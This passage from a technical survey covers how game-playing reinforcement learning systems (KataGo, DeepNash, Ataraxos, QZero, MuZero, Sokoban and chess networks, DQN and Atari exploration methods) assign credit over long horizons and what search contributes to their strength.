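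The ring is the worst known example of a larger family of mistakes. The gift attack, for instance, involves no ring. Ryan Li, a professional, beat the transformer program through a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same opening until the developers added positions from it to the training by hand. KataGo also receives hard-coded information about ladders and liberties because networks tend to misjudge them.

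These mistakes came mostly from a lack of relevant practice. The ring looks more like an exploration problem than a credit-assignment problem. Losing a huge group loses the game, so the reward signal is clear, and KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker once a tiny share of its games contained rings. But it did not learn a general rule about rings, as a person would, so each new variation of the attack worked. KataGo's wins in normal games are still good evidence that a program can learn from distant results, but they are much weaker evidence that it can work out the consequences of its moves in a kind of position it has hardly ever seen.

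### DeepMind's own programs

Nobody outside DeepMind can train an attacker against the versions of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero that played the published matches. The closest evidence, described by Wang and colleagues, comes from a separate project by a team under Finbarr Timbers. That team trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero built with the original code. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits the replica played somewhere between the level of a top-300 human and slightly superhuman. AlphaZero used close to a million visits per move in its matches, so the result doesn't show that the full program would have lost.

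The ring attack also works on other open programs that copied DeepMind's approach. Without further training, the attacker built to beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and people have since beaten both with rings. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are probably vulnerable too.

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol is a harder case because it also judged positions with rollouts. In some of those, the ring would have been captured, which might have given AlphaGo some protection, but the KataGo experiments cannot settle whether it did. They also cover only Go, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so it is an open question whether AlphaZero has comparable weaknesses in chess or shogi.

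## Stratego and Go without search: DeepNash and QZero

AlphaZero and KataGo used tree search throughout their training, but two later systems learned long games without it. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego in 2022, and QZero, from the Chinese company NetEase, learned Go in work published in January 2026.

### Why Stratego resists search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a 10-by-10 board, and then the players take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, in which the players reveal the two pieces and the weaker one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or all of the opponent's movable pieces. A game takes about 1,000 turns, and according to *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), it is not obvious how much each action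 contributes to the result.

A Go program searches from a board that both players can see, but a Stratego program would have to allow for every arrangement of hidden pieces the opponent might have chosen. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

Good play also has to be unpredictable, since opponents can learn to find a Flag that is always hidden in the same corner. The usual goal is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the points on average, whatever the opponent does.

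Ordinary self-play often fails to find an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails, the first then switches to tails, and the cycle can repeat forever. At the equilibrium, both show heads half the time.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

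DeepNash stops the chase with a method called regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps that repeat:

1. Choose a reference policy and change the rewards. A player who picks an action with a higher probability than the reference policy gives it pays a penalty, which goes to the opponent.
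2. Train both players on the changed game until their policies settle. Training makes an action more likely whenever it does better than the player's average, while the penalty pulls the policies back toward the reference and damps the chase.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference and start again.

The changed reward is

r_new = r − η log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + η log(π′(b)/ρ′(b))

Here a and b are the actions of the player and the opponent, π and π′ are their policies, ρ and ρ′ are the reference policies, and η sets the strength of the penalty. DeepNash used η = 0.2.

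If both reference policies in matching pennies show heads 99.9% of the time, then after one round the player who wants a match shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. The settled policies satisfy π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × e^(Q(a)/η), where ρ is the reference policy and Q(a) is the average reward for action a. Two more rounds give about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. A proof shows that every round brings the policies closer to the equilibrium if they settle completely. DeepNash only approximates this, because it trains a neural network for a fixed number of updates in each round.

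### Learning from whole games

DeepNash learned without human games. The only reward from the game was for the final result, with no discounting. Training also applied a penalty at every move, but it measured how far the policy had moved from a reference policy and gave no information about who was winning.

Perolat and colleagues stored complete games and computed the returns backward from the end, without bootstrapping. This avoids copying errors from one value estimate to another but makes the estimates noisier. DeepNash makes two decisions per move, choosing a piece and then a square, and a training game could run to 3,600 decisions. To average out the noise, the team used about 5.5 billion games and 1,024 TPU nodes.

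The resulting policy gave up immediate gains for later ones. In one game against a human, DeepNash lost two strong pieces early but located most of the opponent's strongest pieces. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70% despite having fewer pieces, and it won. In another game it passed up a capture, probably because the battle would have revealed its second-strongest piece. As in Go, the value function had to learn from final results alone that hidden information has value.

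### Rules added at play time

Perolat and colleagues added several hand-written rules for matches.

- DeepNash dropped any move with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities. A neural network rarely gives a blunder a probability of exactly zero, and this matters in a long game. A blunder with a 0.1% chance per move has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 moves, and an opponent can play waiting moves until it does.
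- Two rules discouraged pointless repeated threats and made the program less willing to drift toward a draw.
- A memory rule kept track of chances that the opponent had passed up. If an unknown piece declined an attack that the strongest piece would have made, DeepNash assumed that it was not the strongest piece. The network itself saw only the last 40 moves.
- Another rule looked two steps ahead. It estimated the best result a move could lead to, and removed the move if even this was clearly worse than the current position.

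So DeepNash did look ahead a little, but only to reject moves. The last rule affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns in online matches against people. Neither this rule nor the memory rule significantly improved its results against a copy of itself without them. Perolat and colleagues kept them because they seemed to prevent mistakes against humans.

### How strong DeepNash was

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs, including two former computer champions. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, an online games platform, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected it to do very well at the World Championship.

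Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and that its final 2022 ranking listed only 25 people. The opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. An exact equilibrium strategy would not lose to them in the long run. DeepNash was a strong player, but not at the level of the best humans.

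### Ataraxos: a cheaper successor with search

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, a much stronger Stratego program. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
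| Training time | 2–3 months on 1,024 TPU nodes | 1 week on 16 graphics chips, plus 4 days on 4 chips |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search at play time | Two-step check that vetoes moves | 40 moves deep |

One of DeepNash's developers gave its training time from memory. Nobody has been able to play the two programs against each other because DeepNash's code no longer works, DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues.

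Ataraxos also trained by self-play without search. It learned to arrange its pieces from final results alone, without bootstrapping. Its training games averaged about 1,300 moves, so an arrangement's only reward came, on average, about that many moves after the program chose it. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned arrangements with random ones, the program was much weaker, though that version also trained on less hardware.

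To evaluate moves, they blended bootstrapped estimates with later results, and they trained only on moves that seemed much better or worse than average. This discarded about three quarters of the data, yet the program learned more from each game and became stronger. Filtering moves this way is a practical answer to Jang's example of the one useful move in 30,000. They also declared training games drawn after 100 moves without a battle, instead of the real limit of 200, which worked better, possibly because it discouraged stalling.

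Ataraxos uses search only at play time. A separate network, trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, generates possible arrangements of them. From these arrangements, Ataraxos simulates play after each candidate move, using its own policy for both sides, and rates the resulting positions with its value network. It then adjusts its move probabilities as one more training step would.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
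|---|---|
| Network alone | 2,095 |
| Search 10 moves deep | 2,189 |
| Search 40 moves deep | 2,218 |
| Search 40 moves deep, free to depart from the network's choices | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score in an even match from 50% to about 67%, while search added over 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero. Elo ratings work poorly in Stratego, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge, but most of the margin over Niemeijer probably came from training. Unrestricted search made the program much worse because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents do not share.

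The results are more direct in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side and shorter games. The network without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, though it beat Niemeijer by only 26 wins to 21.

### QZero: Go without search

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go program that uses no search in training or play. Its single network estimates a value Q for each possible move, and there is no separate policy network. QZero picks its moves at random, with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where the temperature α was 0.081. A move rated 0.1 below another is therefore played about 30% as often. The method is called "entropy-regularised" because training rewards the program for keeping some randomness in its play.

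The reward comes only at the end of the game, and there is no discounting. It isn't quite an outcome-only reward, because it also depends on the margin:

reward = ±(5 + 2 × log₁₀(1 + margin))

A win by half a point earns about 5.4, and a win by 50.5 points earns about 8.4. Liu and Wang added the second term so that the program would keep playing for points once the result was clear.

QZero stores its self-play moves in a memory of up to 300 million and learns from random samples. For each sampled move, the training target is

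Q(s, a) ← r − V(s′), where V(s′) = Σ π(a′) × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′)]

Here s′ is the position after the move, and the minus sign reflects that the opponent moves next. The last term is the bonus for randomness. Since r is zero except at the last move, training has to pass the result back one move at a time through a game of up to 722 moves.

This kind of one-step bootstrapping became less accurate as the chain grew in the combination-lock experiments, and at first it failed here too. In three attempts, the network's outputs all collapsed to the same value and training never recovered. With random weights, almost every target is itself a random guess. Liu and Wang fixed this with an "ignition" phase, in which the network first learned directly from final results (+5 or −5). All three attempts with ignition succeeded. QZero probably also benefited from continuing to play new games, which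 the programs in the combination-lock experiments could not do.

Training QZero took five months on seven consumer graphics cards, one to play the games and six to train the network. Liu and Wang spent the first two months adjusting settings. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs just to generate its games.

In its evaluation, QZero played people on an online Go platform, always choosing the move with the highest Q without searching. Its rank settled at 5 dan on a scale that ends at 9 dan. Liu and Wang estimate that this corresponds to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100 and describe it as comparable to AlphaGo.

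That description is generous. The QZero paper compares QZero with AlphaGo playing without search, which it rates at about 2,200. DeepMind's own tests rated AlphaGo's policy network alone at 1,517. The 2,200 may come from a version rated 2,177, which used search but no rollouts. QZero may therefore be stronger than AlphaGo's policy network alone, but the full program that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, about a thousand points above the 2,200 figure. Ratings from an online platform and from DeepMind's internal tournament are also hard to compare.

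QZero was still improving steadily when the project reported its results. AlphaGo Zero's network, which was trained with search, reached an Elo rating of 3,055 playing without search. That network was also larger than QZero's, so the gap does not show how much the search contributed. Liu and Wang leave open whether computing power is better used for search or for more learning.

### What remains of AlphaZero's setting

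These systems show that RL can assign credit from a result hundreds or even a thousand moves away without a planner to supply intermediate targets. DeepNash and Ataraxos did this without seeing the whole board, so full information is not necessary either. There is less evidence that RL can reach the highest level of play without search. That evidence comes mainly from Barrage Stratego and Generals.io, an online strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. A game of Generals.io easily runs to a thousand moves, according to Charles University's *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program on wins and losses alone for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

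These programs still depend on most of what AlphaZero needed, including fixed rules, clear results and self-play. Even a model-free learner needs a simulator to play in. Ataraxos was cheap to train largely because its simulator could update millions of boards per second. A person playing ten games of Stratego a day would need about 45,000 years to play as many games as Ataraxos did in training, and about 1.5 million years to play as many as DeepNash did.

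## MuZero and Sokoban: where the looking ahead takes place

AlphaZero searches using the real rules of the game, while DeepNash and QZero learn without search. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, searches using a model of the game that it has learned for itself. Researchers can switch this search on and off at different stages, which makes MuZero a good test of what search contributes. In a different test, researchers looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without search and found something that works like a plan.

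### MuZero's three learned functions

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a neural model made of three functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations (the last 8 boards in Go, the last 32 screen images in Atari) into a "hidden state", a grid of numbers.
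- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the reward to expect.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real board.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current situation as a hidden state and then builds a search tree as AlphaZero does, but it uses the dynamics function instead of a simulator to predict the result of each imagined move. It checks which moves are legal only for the real position at the top of the tree. A hidden state only has to lead to good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect them, and the state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen.

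In training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, encodes the first situation and feeds in the next five actions one by one. At each step it compares its predictions with the reward that actually came, the move probabilities that the search produced there, and a target for the value. In board games the value target is the final result, without discounting. Atari games can last 30 minutes, so there the target combines ten real rewards with a later estimate:

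z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

Here u₁ to u₁₀ are the rewards after the next ten decisions, and ν is the search's estimate of the situation that follows them. The discount factor γ is 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of about 333 decisions, or about 22 seconds of play, since MuZero makes one decision every four frames. The model learns to predict five steps, which cover a third of a second. MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari, and each one adds a single step to the tree, so even a search that followed just one line would reach little more than three seconds ahead. Anything later can affect the choice only through the value estimate.

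### MuZero's results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. MuZero still kept up with AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. So a program does not need exact rules to search well, at least in Go. But MuZero did need the real game to practise in, with 1,000 TPUs generating games.

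On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The best earlier system, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A variant that reran the search on past play to learn more from it reached a median of 731% with a hundredth of the data, compared with 431% for the strongest model-free system trained on the same amount. But MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, and did worse than random play on Skiing and Solaris.

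Search at play time mattered far less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, the trained MuZero did well even when it took its moves straight from the policy network, and its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy network had already learned most of what search could add.

Search mattered more during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, the team trained a network of the same size with model-free Q-learning and no search, and its final score was much lower than MuZero's. MuZero learned to play well even with only six simulations per decision, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

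### What the search contributes, and when

MuZero uses search in three ways: to supply the move probabilities that the network learns to copy, to choose moves during training, which affects the situations the network learns from, and to choose moves at test time. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched each use on and off separately in eight tasks: Ms. Pac-Man, the Atari game Hero, a small Pac-Man with random mazes, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control problems. When full search did not supply the training targets, the model looked one step ahead. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

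| Full search supplies targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, and search at test time added only the last ten points. The effect of removing search at test time varied a lot by task. The share of Sokoban levels solved fell from 97% to 85%, and the win rate against the program Pachi in 9-by-9 Go fell from 72% to 40%. The score on Acrobot, which involves swinging a double pendulum upright, fell by two thirds. Scores on the other five tasks fell by at most an eighth.

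In Sokoban, the program also needed search to supply its training targets. When search chose the training moves but did not supply the targets, the program solved no levels. Hamrick and colleagues had expected search to help this way because it compares the alternatives in each situation, as in AlphaGo Zero's training.

The team found that limiting the search tree to a few steps during training made little difference in most tasks. Two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better in both. As in AlphaGo, most of the long-range knowledge must therefore be in the value estimate.

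Extra search at test time helped little. With 625 simulations, the median score was about 5 points lower than with the usual number, probably because errors in the learned model add up. A perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

The team also tried breadth-first search, which explores all moves evenly and uses the value estimates to pick the best. It performed very poorly, even with a perfect simulator, and in Sokoban it did much worse than the policy network alone. This is probably because the value estimates are poor for moves the policy rarely makes, since the network has had little training on the positions they lead to. KataGo's trouble with rings has a similar cause.

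Search did not make up for missing experience either. The team trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from the small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Search with a perfect simulator raised their scores, but the gains levelled off well below the score of a program trained directly on the new kind of maze.

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test tasks, perhaps even Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning. Go is the exception, which fits the large gain AlphaGo Zero got from search. The study's evidence is strongest for the tasks it used, which were mostly predictable and fully visible.

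### Sokoban without a model or a search

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. The game is a standard test of planning because a mistake may make a level unsolvable long before that becomes obvious.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a DeepMind agent on Sokoban with a model-free method, so the agent had no simulator to consult and no separate model of the game. Its recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next, laid out as a grid like the board. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

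The delay before reward was modest. The agent received +1 for each box it put on a target, −1 for each box it took off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 per step. The discount factor was 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of 33 steps, and levels lasted at most 120 steps. Sokoban requires long planning mainly because its sub-goals depend on one another. The shaped rewards can mislead the agent, because pushing a box onto the nearest target earns a point at once but may block the way for the other boxes.

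After a billion steps of practice, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A much larger network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent that used a learned model to predict what would happen solved 84%. The agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by just 3.5% when DeepMind's team tested it on levels with seven.

On a set of very hard levels, a larger version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing, without explicit search. A tree search guided by a small trained network took ten hours but solved 94%, including some levels that the larger network missed.

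Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should also make good use of extra time. They forced the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave its network more passes over the same board. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not benefit. These tests measured only behaviour, so they did not show whether the agent was planning or had learned good rules of thumb.

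### Reading the plan from the network

To address that question, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and examined its memory (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They first used probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. OpenAI had also used probes on its Dota 2 program. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

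The routes changed as the network ran. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's path. A few passes later, the plan used a longer route that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the plan matched its later behaviour increasingly well. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point its plans became accurate.

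A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the team also altered the plans. They built two sets of 200 levels, one with a short and a long route for the agent and the other with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. They then edited the memory so that it encoded "never" on the short route and also encoded the first move of the long one. When they edited the agent's own path, it solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they edited a box's path, the figure was 56–81%. Random edits of the same size succeeded at most 34% of the time, so the agent was acting on the plans.

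In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and found that a probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The median solution in the ordinary training levels is 30 steps long, so the plan often reaches the end of the level.

The extra time helped because the agent otherwise acted too soon. In levels that it solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. The agent also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

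The two groups disagree on whether this is a search. Bush and colleagues interpreted it as a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and that replaces routes that turn out to be impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a score attached to each competing plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the best.

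In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory store the planned moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

The network builds a route one square at a time from both ends. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which lets another route replace it. Stronger routes also suppress weaker ones. When the route-building weights were made 1.4 times as large, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

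So model-free RL can produce real look-ahead, including a partial model of how moves change the board. But the conditions were favourable, because the boards were small and fully visible and the network's memory had the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

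### Chess networks that play without searching

In chess, too, a network can play very well without search. A DeepMind team trained one with 270 million parameters that picks its moves without examining continuations. Its blitz rating on the website Lichess reached 2,895, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes as grandmaster level. The team first published the work as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* and later renamed it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

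According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), instead of learning by RL, the network learned from data that Stockfish had labeled. Stockfish evaluates positions by searching, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search algorithm into a network. This avoided the credit-assignment problem, because the network never had to work out from a distant result which positions were good. The rating shows how much of a search's knowledge a network can store, but not how far ahead the network itself computes, if it does so at all.

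Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, is more relevant to the question because it learned by self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of its networks plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone and won all five of its games against a human rated above 2,100. With search, Leela is rated 3,444 on a list of chess programs, where Stockfish is rated 3,652. Lichess ratings come from a different pool of players, so these figures don't show how much strength Leela loses without search.

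Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead within a single pass. They chose tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They replaced parts of the network's internal activity and measured how its choice of move changed. Replacing the activity on squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect. Switching off a single link that carried information between squares also made the network much less likely to find the right move.

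Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance varied greatly between positions. Seven moves is much less than the 50 steps in Sokoban, but a chess player has many more possible moves than the four in Sokoban and must also allow for an opponent's replies.

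*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where Leela's network seemed to find the solution partway through its computation and then drop it, and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Leela's network was also trained with tree search throughout and may have learned to look ahead by copying the results, whereas the Sokoban agent had no search to copy.

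## Atari: the games in which rewards are rare or late

MuZero failed at both Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, for different reasons. Montezuma's Revenge is mainly an exploration problem, because a program hardly ever finds a reward. Skiing is mainly a credit-assignment problem, because a program gets a reward in every run, but the part that depends on steering well comes only at the end. DeepMind needed a separate remedy for each.

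### The Deep Q-Network

The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. The network takes the last four frames and gives every joystick action a value Q, an estimate of the discounted reward to come. Training moves Q toward

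target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. This is one-step bootstrapping, without any search. DQN's γ was 0.99, a discount horizon of 100 decisions. At one decision every four frames and 60 frames a second, that is about seven seconds of play.

Two additions kept DQN's learning stable. It stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance got much worse when the team switched this off. DQN also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, which it updated only occasionally. To explore, it played a random action some of the time and the highest-rated action otherwise, a rule called ε-greedy.

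DQN reached more than 75% of the human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. But an average score can hide complete failures. DQN scored about 1,300% at Breakout and 0% at Montezuma's Revenge, and the average of the two, 650%, looks far above human level. A median can hide failures too, because on the later benchmark of 57 games, a system could fail completely at 28 and still have a high median.

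### Reaching the first key

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game with 24 rooms in its first level, most of them full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player has to do in the first room before scoring a single point:

1. Climb down a ladder.
2. Jump onto a pole.
3. Jump onto a raised platform.
4. Climb down a second ladder.
5. Walk left and jump to avoid an enemy.
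6. Climb a third ladder.
7. Take the key.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the key is worth 100 points, and the player must then go all the way back to reach a door worth 300, according to *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the key as a product:

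p(key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(jump over skull) × p(up ladder 3)

If each of the five moves had a 1 in 10 chance of success, all five would succeed once in 100,000 attempts on average. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate for random play at about one reward per half a million steps, which is one key in about nine hours of play at the usual four frames per step.

DQN played 200 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge and scored 0. A purely random player would reach the first key about 100 times on average in that many frames, so the key is rare but reachable. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that later programs reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method. Those programs got stuck on the rest of the level, where the next reward can be hundreds of steps away even for a perfect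 player.

Salimans and Chen tested how a program learns when exploration is no longer the obstacle. They recorded one 15-minute demonstration and started the program just before its end. Once at least 20% of the program's attempts matched the demonstration's score, they moved the starting point a little earlier, repeating this until it reached the beginning. In a toy problem that requires N correct actions in a row, this method cuts the learning time from about 2^N steps to about N². The trained program scored 74,500 points, slightly more than the demonstration.

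The agent needed 50 billion frames, about 26 years of play. Its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated a quarter of its actions, so it had partly memorised its route. The experiment shows that exploration was a large part of the difficulty, but it provides little evidence about learning from distant rewards, because a reward was always close to the starting point.

### Skiing and its late penalty

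MIT Technology Review divides the four hardest Atari games in the same way. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a program has to try many strategies before it finds one that works. In Solaris and Skiing, there can be a long wait between an action and its reward. The two groups overlap somewhat, since researchers have also listed Solaris among the games that are hard to explore.

In Skiing, the player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game applies the penalties only at the end. A program that misses a gate therefore gets no sign of it at the time, and the total penalty doesn't show which gates it missed.

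Discounting makes this worse. At the start of a run of 1,000 decisions, the final penalty counts for only 5% of its full size at γ = 0.997, the value MuZero used, compared with 90% at γ = 0.9999. A discounted penalty also shrinks the longer the program delays it, so delaying the finish can have a higher discounted value than finishing. This may be why MuZero scored −29,968, which is worse than the −17,098 scored by random play.

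A designer could try to fix the delay with shaped rewards, but these are hard to design well. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The program learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes a more general method. The program learned to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier situations. It then received a situation's estimated contribution as a reward as soon as it reached that situation. On Skiing, the program did best when it learned how to play from these estimates alone, without the game's own rewards. It solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps.

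### Rewards for novelty

The usual remedy for rare rewards is to give the program an extra reward for seeing something new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes an early version, which estimated how often the program had seen similar screens and gave a larger bonus for unfamiliar ones. With this bonus, DQN explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

Burda and colleagues used a simpler measure of novelty. They trained one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The copy is poor on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as the bonus. The program averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the human tester. Raising the discount factor for the game's own rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 helped a great deal, so the horizon matters even when a program explores well.

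The method scored nothing on Pitfall. Burda and colleagues also describe a limit that more novelty alone would not remove. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The last room is behind two doors, so the player must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, which means giving up the points for opening them. The program hardly ever did this because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

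These bonuses also fade. Once a room is familiar, the program has no reason to go back, even if the way forward leads through it. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, dealt with this by combining two kinds of novelty:

bonus = (1/√n) × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here n is roughly how often the program has been in a similar situation during the current game, and α measures how unfamiliar the situation is across all of training, using Burda and colleagues' method. Because n resets with each game, a familiar room is worth visiting again, though only once or twice per game. To keep the program from chasing irrelevant changes on the screen, the team compared situations using features that help predict which action the program had just taken.

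Never Give Up used one network to learn 32 policies, each of which gave the exploration bonus a different weight. The policy that ignored the bonus had a discount factor of 0.997, and the one that weighted it most had 0.99. Never Give Up averaged 8,400 on Pitfall and was the first program to score above zero on the game without demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

Novelty bonuses probably received some undeserved credit in earlier work. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several of them under the same conditions. The researchers had tuned almost all of them on Montezuma's Revenge. The methods ranked differently on other hard games than on that game, and plain ε-greedy exploration was competitive. The researchers suspect that better learning algorithms had produced much of the progress.

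### Agent57: choosing the horizon

Never Give Up still failed at Skiing and Solaris. Its successor, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented in *Agent57*, was the first RL program to beat the human tester on all 57 games. It made three main changes:

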